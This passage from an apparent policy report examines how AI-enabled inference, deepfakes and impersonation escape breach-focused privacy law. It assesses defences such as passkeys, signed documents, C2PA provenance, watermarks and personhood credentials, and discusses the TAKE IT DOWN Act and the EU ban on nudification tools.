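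Strava responded to the criticism by appealing to consent. It said the map included only workouts users had chosen to share, and that they could opt out. This was true, but a soldier who agrees to share a run probably doesn't think of it as publishing the outline of a base. The soldier's colleagues, who were also at risk, had not agreed to anything. Consent works better when people are told what will be inferred from their data. Landis and Kroll suggest that companies should disclose in their privacy policies when they intend to infer sensitive facts from ordinary ones, and how accurate their methods are.

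The NIST Privacy Framework is a voluntary guide that helps organizations manage privacy risks. It lists 100 desired outcomes, only one of which mentions inference. NIST suggests nine measures for that outcome, from a catalog of hundreds. For each incident, Landis and Kroll asked whether each measure was relevant and whether the organization had taken it.

One of the nine suggested measures is differential privacy, which limits what published data reveal about any one person. It could have protected the edX students and perhaps the taxi passengers, but neither publisher had used it. Five of the nine measures were irrelevant to the Strava and pizza-order cases. Strava had fully carried out one of the relevant measures, keeping personal data to a minimum, but it made no difference.

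The study also found gaps in the catalog. Of the 83 measures that mention personally identifiable information, 40 needed rewriting to account for inference. Many of these treat privacy as protecting certain categories of data, such as names and license numbers. Other measures would have helped, but NIST had not linked them to the outcome on inference. One was a rule about what staff may post on outside websites, which could have kept the soldiers' runs off the map.

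This is good evidence that the framework's text has a gap, but weaker evidence of how much harm filling it would prevent. All four incidents happened before NIST published the framework in 2020. The researchers chose them as illustrations and worked from public documents, so they had to guess whether some measures were in place. The framework is also meant for organizations that hold data, so it is little help to a forum user whose own comments reveal their home town.

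NIST published a draft revision of its Privacy Framework in April 2025 with a new section on AI. The risks it lists include deepfakes that infringe a person's rights over their likeness, according to Jones Day's *NIST Updates Its Privacy Framework to Address AI* (2025). NIST (2026) said the final version would come out in 2026, but it was still a draft on November 5, according to Centraleyes' *NIST Privacy Framework 1.1* (2026).

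### Why nobody reports an inference

Breach notification laws require organizations to tell people when an outsider has gotten their data. California passed the first American one in 2002, and every state now has one. They are based on the idea that something happened to the data at a particular time, and that the organization holding it can find out.

Official definitions reflect this. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) defines a data breach as the use of "a computer intrusion to acquire confidential or secure information". It defines a personal data breach as a leak from a secure location, or an incident in which an unauthorized person copies, views, steals or uses someone's confidential data. The European Union's data protection law likewise begins its definition with "a breach of security".

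The forum comment about hook turns fits none of these definitions. It was never in a secure location, and everyone who read it was allowed to. The forum's records would show only that somebody had opened a page. GPT-4 drew its conclusion on other computers, so the forum could not know about it and had nothing to report. The person who asked GPT-4 knows the answer, but breach laws do not require them to tell the commuter.

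A notice would not help the commuter much anyway. After an ordinary breach, people can change a password or cancel a card, but the commuter can't easily move away from Melbourne. A notice would be more useful to someone whose face appears in a fake nude, because she could ask for its removal. But the website that made the picture is the only organization sure to know about it, and it is unlikely to notify her.

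A lack of breach notices is misleading when models can infer private information without a breach. A dating site could go ten years without a breach while strangers use models to work out the real names of thousands of its users. Anyone who judged the site by its breach notices, such as a regulator or an insurer, would think its users were safe.

Badly anonymized datasets are a partial exception. If outsiders can identify the people in a published dataset, publishing it may have been an unauthorized disclosure that the organization has to report. Landis and Kroll recommend that organizations include such identifications in their records of disclosures. That would help, but only if someone who identifies people in the data tells the organization.

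### Whether breaches still do most of the damage

All this may matter little in practice, because ordinary break-ins still cause most of the damage. The best-known figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from victims and in 2025 began labeling those that mention AI.

| Complaints in 2025 | Number | Reported losses | Share of all losses |
|---|---|---|---|
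| All complaints | 1,008,597 | $20.877 billion | 100% |
| Complaints that mention AI | 22,364 | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Data breaches and personal data breaches | 71,419 | $1.750 billion | 8.4% |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.649 billion | 41.4% |

About 2.2 percent of the complaints mentioned AI. The two breach categories account for roughly twice the losses of the AI complaints, which partly supports the objection, but they make up far less than half of all losses. The largest losses came from people whom fraudsters persuaded to invest.

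The table probably understates the role of breaches, partly because the FBI assigns each complaint to a single type of crime. Business email compromise, in which criminals trick a company into sending them money, cost another $3 billion. It often begins when somebody breaks into an email account, but the FBI does not count those losses under breaches. The ransomware figures also leave out lost business and the cost of repairs.

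SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling", because many victims do not realize that a fraudster used AI. The FBI makes a similar point about investment fraud, and many cases surely do go unrecognized. The true figure is probably higher than $893 million, but the complaints can't establish that, because some of them may not involve fraudsters using AI. A complaint gets the label if it contains any reference to AI. Someone who lost money to a fake company that promised profits from "AI trading" could therefore count, even if the fraudsters wrote every word themselves. So could someone who wrongly suspects that a caller's voice was synthetic.

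The figure is an even worse measure of substitution. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of it, or 71 percent. The FBI says these fraudsters use AI to hold thousands of conversations at once, which saves labor but doesn't replace protected information. Of the AI complaints, 1,264 were about breaches. Scams that imitate a relative in distress, often with a cloned voice, come closer to substitution, and victims reported losing just over $5 million to them.

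The figures leave out frauds by invented people. They also leave out most inferences, because people usually don't know when a stranger has inferred their home town. Some of the worst harms cost the victim no money. The FBI counted 763 harassment or stalking complaints that mentioned AI, which made up 3.4 percent of the AI complaints but less than 0.2 percent of the losses.

Even if breaches caused 90 percent of all damage, the objection would not refute the argument, which is about particular harms and not how common they are. The objection is still a good reason to maintain ordinary security, since a company that neglected passwords because of deepfakes would be more exposed to breaches.

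### Stolen data and public data together

Another objection is that criminals can combine theft and substitution, which the argument treats as alternatives. In Ding Wang and colleagues' study of password guessing, the best results depended on a password the user had chosen for another site. The North Korean programmer hired by KnowBe4 used an altered photograph and a real American's stolen identity. Fox News reports that criminals also use stolen details to pass verification checks on existing accounts.

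Substitution can also lead to theft. The FBI describes job applicants who fake their voices, and perhaps their faces, in online interviews. They usually seem to want access to the employer's computer network rather than the salary. If they are hired, the company gives them a log-in, so they don't have to steal one.

The objection is correct, and it shows that the first premise is too simple. Access control can reduce a harm without preventing it entirely. Suppose an imitator with only public recordings fools a bank in 20 percent of attempts, and one who also has stolen recordings of the customer's calls to the bank succeeds in 30 percent. Protecting the recordings of those calls is worthwhile because it would prevent a third of the second imitator's successes, but data security could not prevent the other two thirds.

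How much a thief learns from stolen data depends on what is already public. If a friend's posted greeting has revealed someone's birthday, a thief gains almost nothing by finding it in a stolen personnel file, but the file may still contain a salary or a medical condition that no post hints at. When choosing what to protect most carefully, organizations should therefore consider both how sensitive each fact is and whether an outsider could already work it out.

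### When a change of cost is a change of kind

Skilled people could always forge documents, imitate voices and trace anonymous writers, so one might say that only the price has changed. Lermen and colleagues largely accept this about their own work, writing that their models use the same clues a skilled investigator would recognize and differ mainly in cost.

American judges have faced the same question about the police, who could always follow a suspect through the streets. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), officers had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and monitored it for 28 days. All nine justices agreed that this was a search under the Constitution, though for different reasons. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following someone for four weeks required a large team,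 so the police rarely did it.

Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, turned this idea into a rough rule that a new way of tracking people violates their expectations of privacy if it is at least ten times cheaper than the old way. They draw on the legal scholar Harry Surden, who argued that high costs can protect people much as a legal right does. When technology removes the cost, lawmakers can replace the lost protection with a legal one.

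Phone tracking has made surveillance much cheaper. Five federal agents secretly following someone on foot cost an estimated $250 an hour. Tracking the person's phone could cost as little as $0.04 an hour, more than 6,000 times less, according to Gizmodo's *It's Insanely Cheap for Cops to Track Your Cell Phone*.

Inference by language models easily passes the tenfold test. Staab and colleagues estimate that it costs about a hundredth as much as using human readers. Lermen and colleagues spent at most $4 on each attempt to identify someone, while a federal agent doing the same work for three hours would cost $150 at Bankston and Soltani's rate of $50 an hour. But a model doesn't make a random door code any cheaper to guess, so the test gives sensible results at both extremes.

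Still, the tenfold threshold is arbitrary, and Bankston and Soltani proposed it only for location tracking by the police. The starting cost also matters. If the cost of identifying an anonymous writer fell from $10 million to $1 million, hardly anyone would be in more danger.

A better test is to compare the cost with what the attacker hopes to gain. Suppose a fraudster can expect to make $20 from learning who an average forum user is. If identifying each person costs $150, only unusually rich targets are worth pursuing, but if it costs $4, everyone on the forum is. The lower cost removes the average user's protection, which was that nobody would bother to identify them. It changes much less for a dissident whom a government would pay $100,000 to find, since the government could already afford an investigator.

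Besides money, the need for other people's help was an obstacle. A man who wanted a fake nude of a colleague once had to make it himself or ask someone with the skill, who might refuse or tell her. The swindlers who impersonated France's defense minister needed a mask maker, and anyone they involved could have gone to the police. A commercial chatbot may also refuse, and the company that runs it may keep a record of the request. An open-weight model on the man's own computer may not refuse, and nobody else has to know that he asked.

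## Proof of identity and origin that does not rest on appearance

An impostor running an AI model on their own computer can copy a bank customer's face and voice, but can't work out a random number stored in the customer's phone. The bank can therefore ask for proof that depends on that number instead of judging how the customer looks or sounds. It can also contact the customer through a channel the impostor doesn't control.

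### How a digital signature works

A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can calculate but anyone can check. Logging in with one takes four steps:

1. The customer's phone creates a key pair, which consists of a private key that stays secret and a matching public key that the phone gives to the bank.
2. When someone tries to log in as the customer, the bank sends a challenge, which is a long random number it has not used before.
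3. The phone combines the challenge with the private key and sends back the result, which is the signature.
4. The bank uses the public key to check that the signature fits the challenge.

A toy version of RSA shows the arithmetic. The public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. The bank sends the challenge 5. The phone multiplies seven 5s together to get 78,125, divides by 33 and replies with the remainder, 14. The bank multiplies three 14s together to get 2,744 and divides by 33. The remainder is 5, which matches the challenge. Anyone can factor 33 into 3 and 11 and work out the private key from those numbers, so real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long.

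The bank's check uses only the challenge, the signature and the public key, so even a perfect imitation of the customer does not help an impostor pass. The private key is random and unrelated to the customer's photographs or recordings. An old signature also fails, because it was made for an old challenge. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the institute's current digital identity guidelines (SP 800-63-4), requires a challenge to be at least 64 bits long. A random challenge of that length has about a one in 18 quintillion chance of repeating a particular old one.

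An attacker can still steal the phone and its PIN, infect the phone with malicious software, or find a mathematical shortcut from the public key to the private one, perhaps using the weaknesses that models found in cryptography in 2026. All of these attacks are breaches, whereas an attacker can fool a voice check without one. Requiring a signature therefore makes ordinary security useful again.

### Passkeys and codes

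Passkeys apply this method to websites. The customer unlocks the private key with a PIN, a fingerprint or a face scan on the phone. A deepfake of the customer's face is of little use to a stranger without the phone, because the phone does the scan. NIST allows fingerprints and faces in log-ins only together with a physical device, and prefers that the device do the comparison.

Each passkey also works with only one web address, so a fake log-in page at another address can't get a usable signature. The thieves of 2014 relied on emails that asked for passwords, and someone with only a passkey would have had no password to give them. NIST calls this phishing resistance, which protects people "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant".

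One-time codes lack this protection, even though they also show that someone has the phone. A fraudster with a cloned voice can pose as a colleague or a bank employee and ask the victim to read the code aloud. NIST therefore doesn't count any code that people enter by hand as phishing-resistant. It still allows codes sent by text message or phone call but classes them as "restricted", so organizations that use them must explain the risks and offer an alternative. It no longer accepts log-ins that need only a tap on "approve", because attackers can send requests until a tired user gives in.

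### Passports and wallets

Most modern passports contain a chip with the holder's details and photograph, both digitally signed by the issuing country. If a forger changes one letter of the name, the signature no longer matches. Many chips also hold a private key and can use it to answer a challenge, which shows that the chip is the original and not a copy.

Checking a document's digital signature would defeat the kind of fake sold in the New York case, since an image generator can draw a convincing French passport but can't produce France's digital signature. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require "superior" evidence of identity, the top grade, to carry the issuer's digital signature. The issuer must also have confirmed in an attended session that the holder physically exists.

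A valid signature doesn't show that the right person is holding the passport. The Hong Kong group had real identity cards and needed only matching faces. Someone who checks a signed passport remotely still has to compare faces, and a thief can try to fool that comparison with a deepfake. But the thief needs a real passport for each victim, which is much harder to get than a picture of one.

A digital identity wallet is a phone app that holds documents signed by their issuers. It can reveal less than a plastic card does. For example, a wallet can prove to a bar that a customer is over 18 without giving the customer's name or date of birth.

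The European Union set a deadline of December 24, 2026, for every member state to offer a digital identity wallet, and nearly all will miss it. Only three of the 27 had delivered one by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). In early December, a Latvian official said practically no country would be ready in time, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The Commission was still developing certification requirements, which may be why the official seemed not to count the three existing wallets. Latvia's wallet will be optional.

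Digital rights groups warn that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026). A careless design would create that risk. If a wallet showed the same government signature to a bar, a pharmacy and a dating site, the three could compare records and discover that one person had visited them all, even without a name. More advanced signatures let a phone prove that it holds a valid signature without showing it. A group of prominent cryptographers urged the EU to adopt these in *Cryptographers' Feedback on the EU Digital Identity's ARF* (2024).

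### Call-backs and second approvers

Few requests for money arrive with a digital signature, but a company can check a request by calling the person who supposedly made it. A fraudster who copies a lawyer's voice, as in the Fideuram case, can place a call but normally can't answer the lawyer's phone. The company must take the number from its own records, because a fraudster can put a false number in a message or fake the one shown by caller ID.

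Call-backs are weaker than signatures because criminals sometimes persuade a phone company to transfer a victim's number to them. NIST advises organizations to look for warning signs, such as a recent SIM card change, before sending a code by phone. The same precaution makes sense before a call-back.

A question can also verify identity if the answer can't be worked out from public information. In 2024, Bloomberg reported that a Ferrari executive received a call from someone who sounded like the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. Unlike a pet's name, the answer came from a recent private conversation. But the executive asked only because the call already seemed suspicious, so companies can't rely on such questions as their main defense.

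Many companies require a second person to approve large payments. Suppose a fraudster can fool any one employee 20 percent of the time. If two employees check a request independently, the fraudster fools both only 4 percent of the time. If the second employee just asks the first whether the request is genuine, the figure stays close to 20 percent, because a fooled first employee will say yes. The same problem arose at Arup, where the fraudsters controlled the whole video call, so several familiar faces were hardly better evidence than one.

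### What official guidance now requires

NIST published the current guidelines in July 2025. They cover people who use US government systems online, though private companies often follow them. NIST treats AI as a way to carry out older attacks, such as document forgery, on a larger scale, rather than as a separate kind of threat.

An earlier edition of NIST's digital identity guidelines dropped security questions as a way to log in, partly because the answers are often "private but not secret", as *B.4 Authenticators and Verifiers* explains. The current edition also bars organizations from verifying a new customer's identity by asking about personal facts, though they may still ask such questions as an extra check for fraud.

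The rule on voices, in the volume on logging in, is just as blunt: "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." But the volume on enrolling new users still lists voiceprints among the characteristics that software may compare, so the ban seems incomplete.

NIST still allows face recognition, but its accuracy standards offer limited protection against deliberate impersonation. The software may mistake one person for another no more than once in 10,000 comparisons, but the log-in standard measures this with impostors who make no effort to look like the target. For remote enrollment, a separate test requires the software to accept fewer than 7 percent of deliberate tricks in front of the camera. For pictures of documents, NIST lets automated checks reject up to 10 percent of genuine documents and accept up to 10 percent of fakes. At that rate, 1,000 of the 10,000 fakes in the New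 York case could have passed.

Organizations must therefore also confirm the details with a reliable source, such as the motor vehicle department that issued a license. This check should catch many invented people.

NIST warns that all types of remote identity check are in some way vulnerable to forged pictures and videos that an attacker feeds into the system in place of the camera's picture. It requires organizations to look for signs of this and to examine everything applicants submit for signs of forgery. During video calls, staff must ask applicants for actions they can't predict, such as moving an object in front of the face.

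NIST concedes that even live capture and checks for a real face can't stop every such attack. Looking for signs of forgery is probably an especially weak defense, because detection programs did badly on clips from new generators. NIST's highest level of enrollment avoids much of the problem by requiring applicants to appear in person at a site the enrolling organization controls.

Auditors have started to test companies against the new rules. In July 2026, Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reported that the certification body Kantara had added detection of fakes inserted in this way to its criteria.

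### Where a picture came from

Signatures can also provide provenance, which is verifiable information about where a file came from and how it was changed. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A camera that supports C2PA signs a record of each picture at capture, and editing software can add signed entries for later changes. Anyone can then check whether the picture still matches its record.

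The record shows which device or program signed the file, but it can't show that the scene was real, since a camera will sign a photograph of a staged event. Cameras can also have faults. In 2025, Nikon revoked its cameras' signing certificates after a photographer found a way to make one model sign a picture it had not taken.

A watermark marks the content itself instead of attaching a record. In an image, it can be a pattern of changes too small to see. In text, it can be a slight bias in the model's choice of words, which a detector can pick up over a long enough passage. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024), Google researchers compared nearly 20 million chatbot responses with and without a watermark, and users rated them about equally, though some critics argue that watermarking makes the writing worse.

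The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can detect. The requirement took effect on August 2, 2026, but systems already on the market had until December 2. A large company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

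The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives companies a voluntary way to comply with the law. About 190 organizations had signed by the end of July, according to the Commission, and MLex's *Meta and Google join nearly 200 organizations* (2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among them. The code calls for at least two layers of marking for most content, usually a signed record and a watermark, because no single technique meets all the law's requirements, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, says C2PA is the only technology that meets the code's criteria for the signed record.

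Companies that sign the code must also offer the public a free way to detect their marks. For now, a fact-checker has to try each company's detector in turn. The code gives companies until February 2, 2027, to make their detectors work together.

A missing mark doesn't prove that a picture is real. Records can disappear when someone copies or re-uploads a file, as Mondaq points out. The business federation FEDIL notes that the law doesn't require marks on content published before the duty began. The law also exempts AI that only assists with standard editing, and someone who runs an open-weight model privately may be able to leave the mark out.

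Suppose half the pictures that reach a newsroom are AI-generated, and 60 percent of those carry a readable mark. If no real photograph has one, an unmarked picture has a 29 percent chance of being AI-generated, down from 50 percent. In ordinary cases, a missing mark is therefore some evidence that a picture is real. But a careful forger will make sure that a fake has no readable mark, so the newsroom can learn almost nothing from a missing mark when the picture could come from such a forger.

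*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under plausible assumptions, a determined attacker can remove any watermark without noticeably damaging the content. Other researchers have copied some watermarks onto genuine pictures, which could help someone dismiss a real photograph as fake.

Marks also help only if platforms show them to people. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a C2PA record to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers it wasn't real. That test came before the EU duty began, so platforms may do better now. But Meta has warned that too many labels can end up "overwhelming people", according to PPC Land.

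AI marks are still useful for identifying fakes made by people who are careless or have nothing to hide. Their basic weakness against fraud is that they require the faker's cooperation. Signed camera records require cooperation only from honest people, who usually want viewers to believe them. If a newspaper signs all its photographs, readers have a reason to doubt an unsigned one attributed to it.

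### Proving that someone is human

A website's operator may not need to know who its users are, only that each is a real person and that nobody has many accounts. In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues propose a credential that proves this without revealing a name. An issuer, such as a government, checks that an applicant is a real person who does not already have one of its credentials. The applicant's phone can then prove to any website that it holds a valid credential, without showing which one.

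Each website sees a different pseudonym for the same user, so two websites can't match their records of that person. But a user's pseudonym on any one website stays the same, so a banned user can't simply return as someone new. The scheme relies on AI being unable to appear in person or break strong cryptography, as was the case in 2024. The discoveries of 2026 make the limit on breaking cryptography less certain, at least for older systems.

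A credential limits the scale of abuse. If a website allows only one account per credential, a spammer who wants 1,000 accounts needs credentials from 1,000 people. But a credential doesn't prove that a human wrote a particular post, because its holder can let a chatbot do the writing or rent the credential to a spammer.

The best-known attempt to show that people are human without naming them is World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It scans people's irises, which they can't change if something goes wrong, to check that they haven't signed up before. Kenya suspended the scanning in 2023 and Spain's data protection authority ordered a halt in 2024, both over concerns that included the handling of personal data.

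### Costs and disputes

People lose their phones, so every system based on keys needs a way to recover accounts, and attackers can target the recovery process instead of the keys. NIST forbids sending log-in codes by email but lets organizations email recovery codes. An account with a strong passkey may therefore be only as safe as its owner's email account.

Help desks are another weak point. In a 2025 lawsuit, the bleach maker Clorox alleged that an attacker had called its outsourced help desk and got passwords reset without proving who they were. The contractor, Cognizant, denied responsibility. If the allegation is true, the attacker did not need a cloned voice. Such attacks would be harder if help desks alerted the account owner at every known address and waited a day before restoring access, but the wait would also delay honest people who are locked out.

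Stricter checks also exclude people. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity, and many others have no suitable phone. NIST recommends having trained staff who can make exceptions, for example for people who are homeless or have lost their documents in a disaster, and letting someone who has already proved their identity vouch for the applicant. These measures are humane and probably necessary, but they bring back human judgment, which an impostor can try to exploit.

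Whoever issues the credentials gains power over the people who need them. If a government can cancel a wallet that people use for banking, travel and work, a mistake or a grudge could shut someone out of all three. Adler and colleagues favor having several issuers. This reduces each issuer's power but weakens the limit on accounts, since a person could get a credential from every issuer. With five issuers, a website that accepts them all might have to allow five accounts per person.

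People may lose anonymity even if the cryptography works perfectly. Many websites don't ask for identification today because checking it is expensive and annoys users. When a wallet reduces the check to one tap, more websites may ask, and some will require a name when proof of age would be enough. Practical obscurity weakened in the same way as personal information became easier to find. A credential that hides the user's name helps only if websites accept it, and those that make money from personal data have a reason to refuse it.

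### Harms with no identity check

Signatures and call-backs can stop someone from impersonating someone else to a bank or employer. They do little against inference, which involves no impersonation. Provenance records could even make inference easier if they reveal when and where someone took a picture. According to IPTC, the EU code partly guards against this by asking companies to leave privacy-sensitive details out of their marks unless those details are strictly necessary or the user asks for them.

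These measures also do little against fake intimate images, because people who share them don't check for a signature. A signed original may help the woman in the picture prove that it is fake, but it doesn't undo her humiliation. The EU's ban on AI systems that make such images deals with the harm more directly. It took effect on the same day that the grace period for marking ended.

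## Laws that regulate outputs and uses instead of access

The man who went to prison for breaking into celebrities' accounts pleaded guilty under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 US law against accessing computers without authorization. That law doesn't cover a student who makes a fake nude from a yearbook portrait, or a stranger who works out a forum user's home town from a comment, because neither has broken into anything. To address such acts, lawmakers have to regulate what people make, what they conclude about others or what they do with the result. So far they have done the most about intimate images.

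### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a US federal crime to knowingly publish certain intimate pictures of identifiable people online, whether real or fake. A fake counts as a "digital forgery" if a reasonable person could not tell it from an authentic picture. If the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it, and that the picture is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person is a minor. Threatening to publish a forgery can bring up to 18 months, or 30 months if it shows a minor.

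Publishing a real picture of an adult is an offense only if the publisher knew, or should have known, that the person could expect privacy when the picture was taken or obtained. A fake doesn't record a private moment, so for fakes Congress replaced this condition with a requirement that the person did not consent to publication.

The Act does not punish someone who makes a forgery without sharing it. It is also unclear whether it covers a picture with a large caption saying it is fake, since a reasonable viewer would not be deceived. The law in England and Wales goes further. Since early 2026, it has been a crime there to create such a forgery of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one.

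The first person convicted under the Act was James Strahler, an Ohio man who pleaded guilty in April 2026. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reports that he used more than 100 AI models on his phone and made over 700 images to post on a website for child sexual abuse material. He later received a 15-year sentence, according to 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. Most of that sentence probably reflects his other crimes, which included cyberstalking, so the case shows little about how the Act would work against a student who posts one fake of a classmate.

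The US Department of Justice has also cited the Act in seizing websites that published fake nudes of famous women, including CFAKE.com.

Since May 19, 2026, the Act has also required websites and apps that mainly host users' content to remove an intimate picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces these rules, and platforms that fail to comply risk civil penalties. The agency's chairman wrote to 15 companies, including X, Meta and TikTok, before these rules took effect (FTC, 2026).

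### How a platform recognizes a copy

Platforms usually find copies by hash matching, which compares short strings of digits that a program calculates from files. Changing one pixel changes the whole string in an ordinary hash, so ordinary hashes find only exact duplicates. A perceptual hash describes the broad pattern of light and dark in a picture and changes little when someone shrinks or slightly brightens the picture.

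PDQ, a perceptual hash that Meta released in 2019, is 256 bits long. Two unrelated pictures typically differ in about half of those bits, or 128. Meta suggests treating two pictures as the same if they differ in 31 bits or fewer, which leaves a wide margin against matching unrelated pictures.

Companies can share hashes without sharing the pictures. StopNCII.org lets adults calculate a hash on their own phone and passes only the hash to participating platforms. Inside Privacy (2026) reports that the FTC advises platforms to consider hashing to keep removed pictures from reappearing, and to share the hashes with StopNCII.org and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

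Hash matching works well for stolen photographs because a thief has only so many of them. Someone with an image generator can start from the same yearbook portrait and get a new pose and background every time. The new picture's hash will usually differ from the old one's about as much as the hash of a stranger's picture would, so the software finds no match. The new picture also isn't a "known identical copy" under the Act, so the victim has to find it and send another request, and the platform then has another 48 hours. If a classmate posted one new fake a day and the victim reported each at once, a platform that always took the full 48 hours would comply with the law and still have two fakes online at any time.

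A platform could search for the victim's face instead of a particular picture. But it would then have to scan the faces of everyone in the intimate pictures it hosts, including people who posted pictures of themselves. Many of them would reasonably object.

### The risk of wrongful removal

Critics of the Act worry more about platforms removing too much content than too little. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025) accepts that nonconsensual images do serious harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship".

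The argument is that platforms have more reason to grant a removal request than to refuse it. A platform may face a penalty for wrongly refusing, but it is immune from liability if it wrongly removes a picture in good faith. A request needs little more than a signature, the picture's location and a brief statement that the requester believes in good faith that the picture is not consensual. Unlike American copyright law, the Act does not let people contest the removal of something they posted, or make those who knowingly send false claims liable for damages. Someone could therefore use the Act to suppress news photographs or lawful pornography.

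Defenders can reply that wrongly leaving a picture up is more serious than wrongly removing one, because a platform can restore a removed picture but nobody can undo two days of circulation around a school. The Act also covers only intimate pictures, so a platform can quickly and safely reject a request about a politician's speech. And the immunity applies only when the facts make unlawful publication "apparent", so it may not cover a company that deletes everything anyone reports.

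That last limit has less effect than it appears to, because people can rarely sue a platform for removing their posts even without it. The dispute depends mostly on how many removal requests are false and how many of those lead to removal. The FTC could help settle it by requiring large platforms to publish both figures, based on a sample of requests that outsiders have checked.

### The European ban on the tools

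Since December 2, 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act, has banned marketing, launching or using AI systems that make realistic intimate pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent. "Now we are stopping it at source," said Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the law, as quoted in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026).

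The consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and it must cover that particular use of AI. A woman who posts a beach photograph has not given this consent, and the person who uploads her picture cannot give it for her by ticking a box. A service designed to make such images must be able to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown.

A company breaks the law if it provides a system whose purpose is to make nonconsensual intimate material. It also breaks the law if its system has other purposes, but users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes, and the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. These safeguards must keep up with the state of the art, and could include removing material from the training data, teaching the model to refuse, and filtering what it produces. The second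 rule matters most for general chatbots such as Grok, whose makers can say that they never intended such use.

Under the law, a picture is realistic if the face or body looks credible, regardless of the context, so labeling it "AI-generated" probably makes no difference. However, the ban excludes pictures that do not expose intimate parts, so it would not cover many of the swimwear pictures that Grok posted on X in January.

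The AI Act's rules for users also exempt people who use a system for purely personal purposes. The ban therefore seems not to cover a man who makes a fake of a colleague at home, though it covers the company whose tool he uses. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to punish people who make and then share such images, but the states have until June 2027 to comply.

Companies that violate the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide annual revenue. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta that day what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. Austria had not yet named an authority to enforce the ban, according to the country's Green party (Grüne, 2026).

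Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most visited "nudifier" websites were still reachable from Germany and Italy on the ban's first morning. The ten sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. The tenth site, which is governed by Estonian law, appeared to have been taken down, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). A first-day count is almost no evidence of whether the ban will work, since no authority could have investigated and fined anyone by then, but it does show that most of the operators did not withdraw voluntarily.

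Mantzarlis and a colleague also tested ten sites with a realistic picture of a nonexistent woman or man, to avoid using a real person's photograph. No site rejected the picture because of its content, and six produced a nude for free. This is strong evidence of weak safeguards, but it doesn't prove that the sites broke the law, which protects only identifiable real people. A site could claim that it would have rejected a picture of a real person. The investigators therefore suggest letting regulators test the sites with pictures that volunteers have donated for the purpose.

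Europe's older rules mostly apply after an image exists. The Digital Services Act regulates platforms and search engines but not stand-alone apps, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) write in *Targeted and Ignored* that no EU law sets a fixed deadline for removing an image, whereas the United States and Britain now require removal within 48 hours.

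Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They report that sexual deepfakes depict or are "associated with" about one in six of the women. That figure includes pages that merely link a member's biography to a nudifier, and search results whose content may never have existed. They found live fake images of eight members, all women, which is about 3 percent of the Parliament's women.

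### Rights over a likeness

Some lawmakers want to give everyone a general right over their face and voice instead of banning one kind of picture. American law has long had a narrower version. In 1902, New York's highest court ruled against Abigail Roberson, a teenager whose portrait a flour company had printed on 25,000 advertisements without asking her. The next year, the state passed a law against using a person's name or picture for advertising or trade without consent. Such laws cover commercial uses, so they usually wouldn't apply to a student who passes around a fake nude.

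The Danish government proposed a broader right in 2025, in an amendment to its copyright law. It would let people demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice that others had shared publicly without their consent, and claim compensation. The right would last until 50 years after death and would not normally cover satire or parody.

In the United States, the proposed NO FAKES Act, reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would let people sue over realistic digital replicas of their voice or likeness made available without permission. It would also cover products designed mainly to make unauthorized replicas of particular people. News, commentary and parody would be exempt. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects voices in a similar way and also applies to tools whose main purpose is unauthorized imitation.

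These laws would help with harms that the rules on intimate images miss, such as a fake recording in which a teacher appears to make racist remarks. But they put more of the burden on the victim, who has to find out who made the imitation and may have to pay a lawyer. They would hardly have deterred the criminals who cloned a lawyer's voice to defraud Fideuram, since those people were already committing a much more serious crime.

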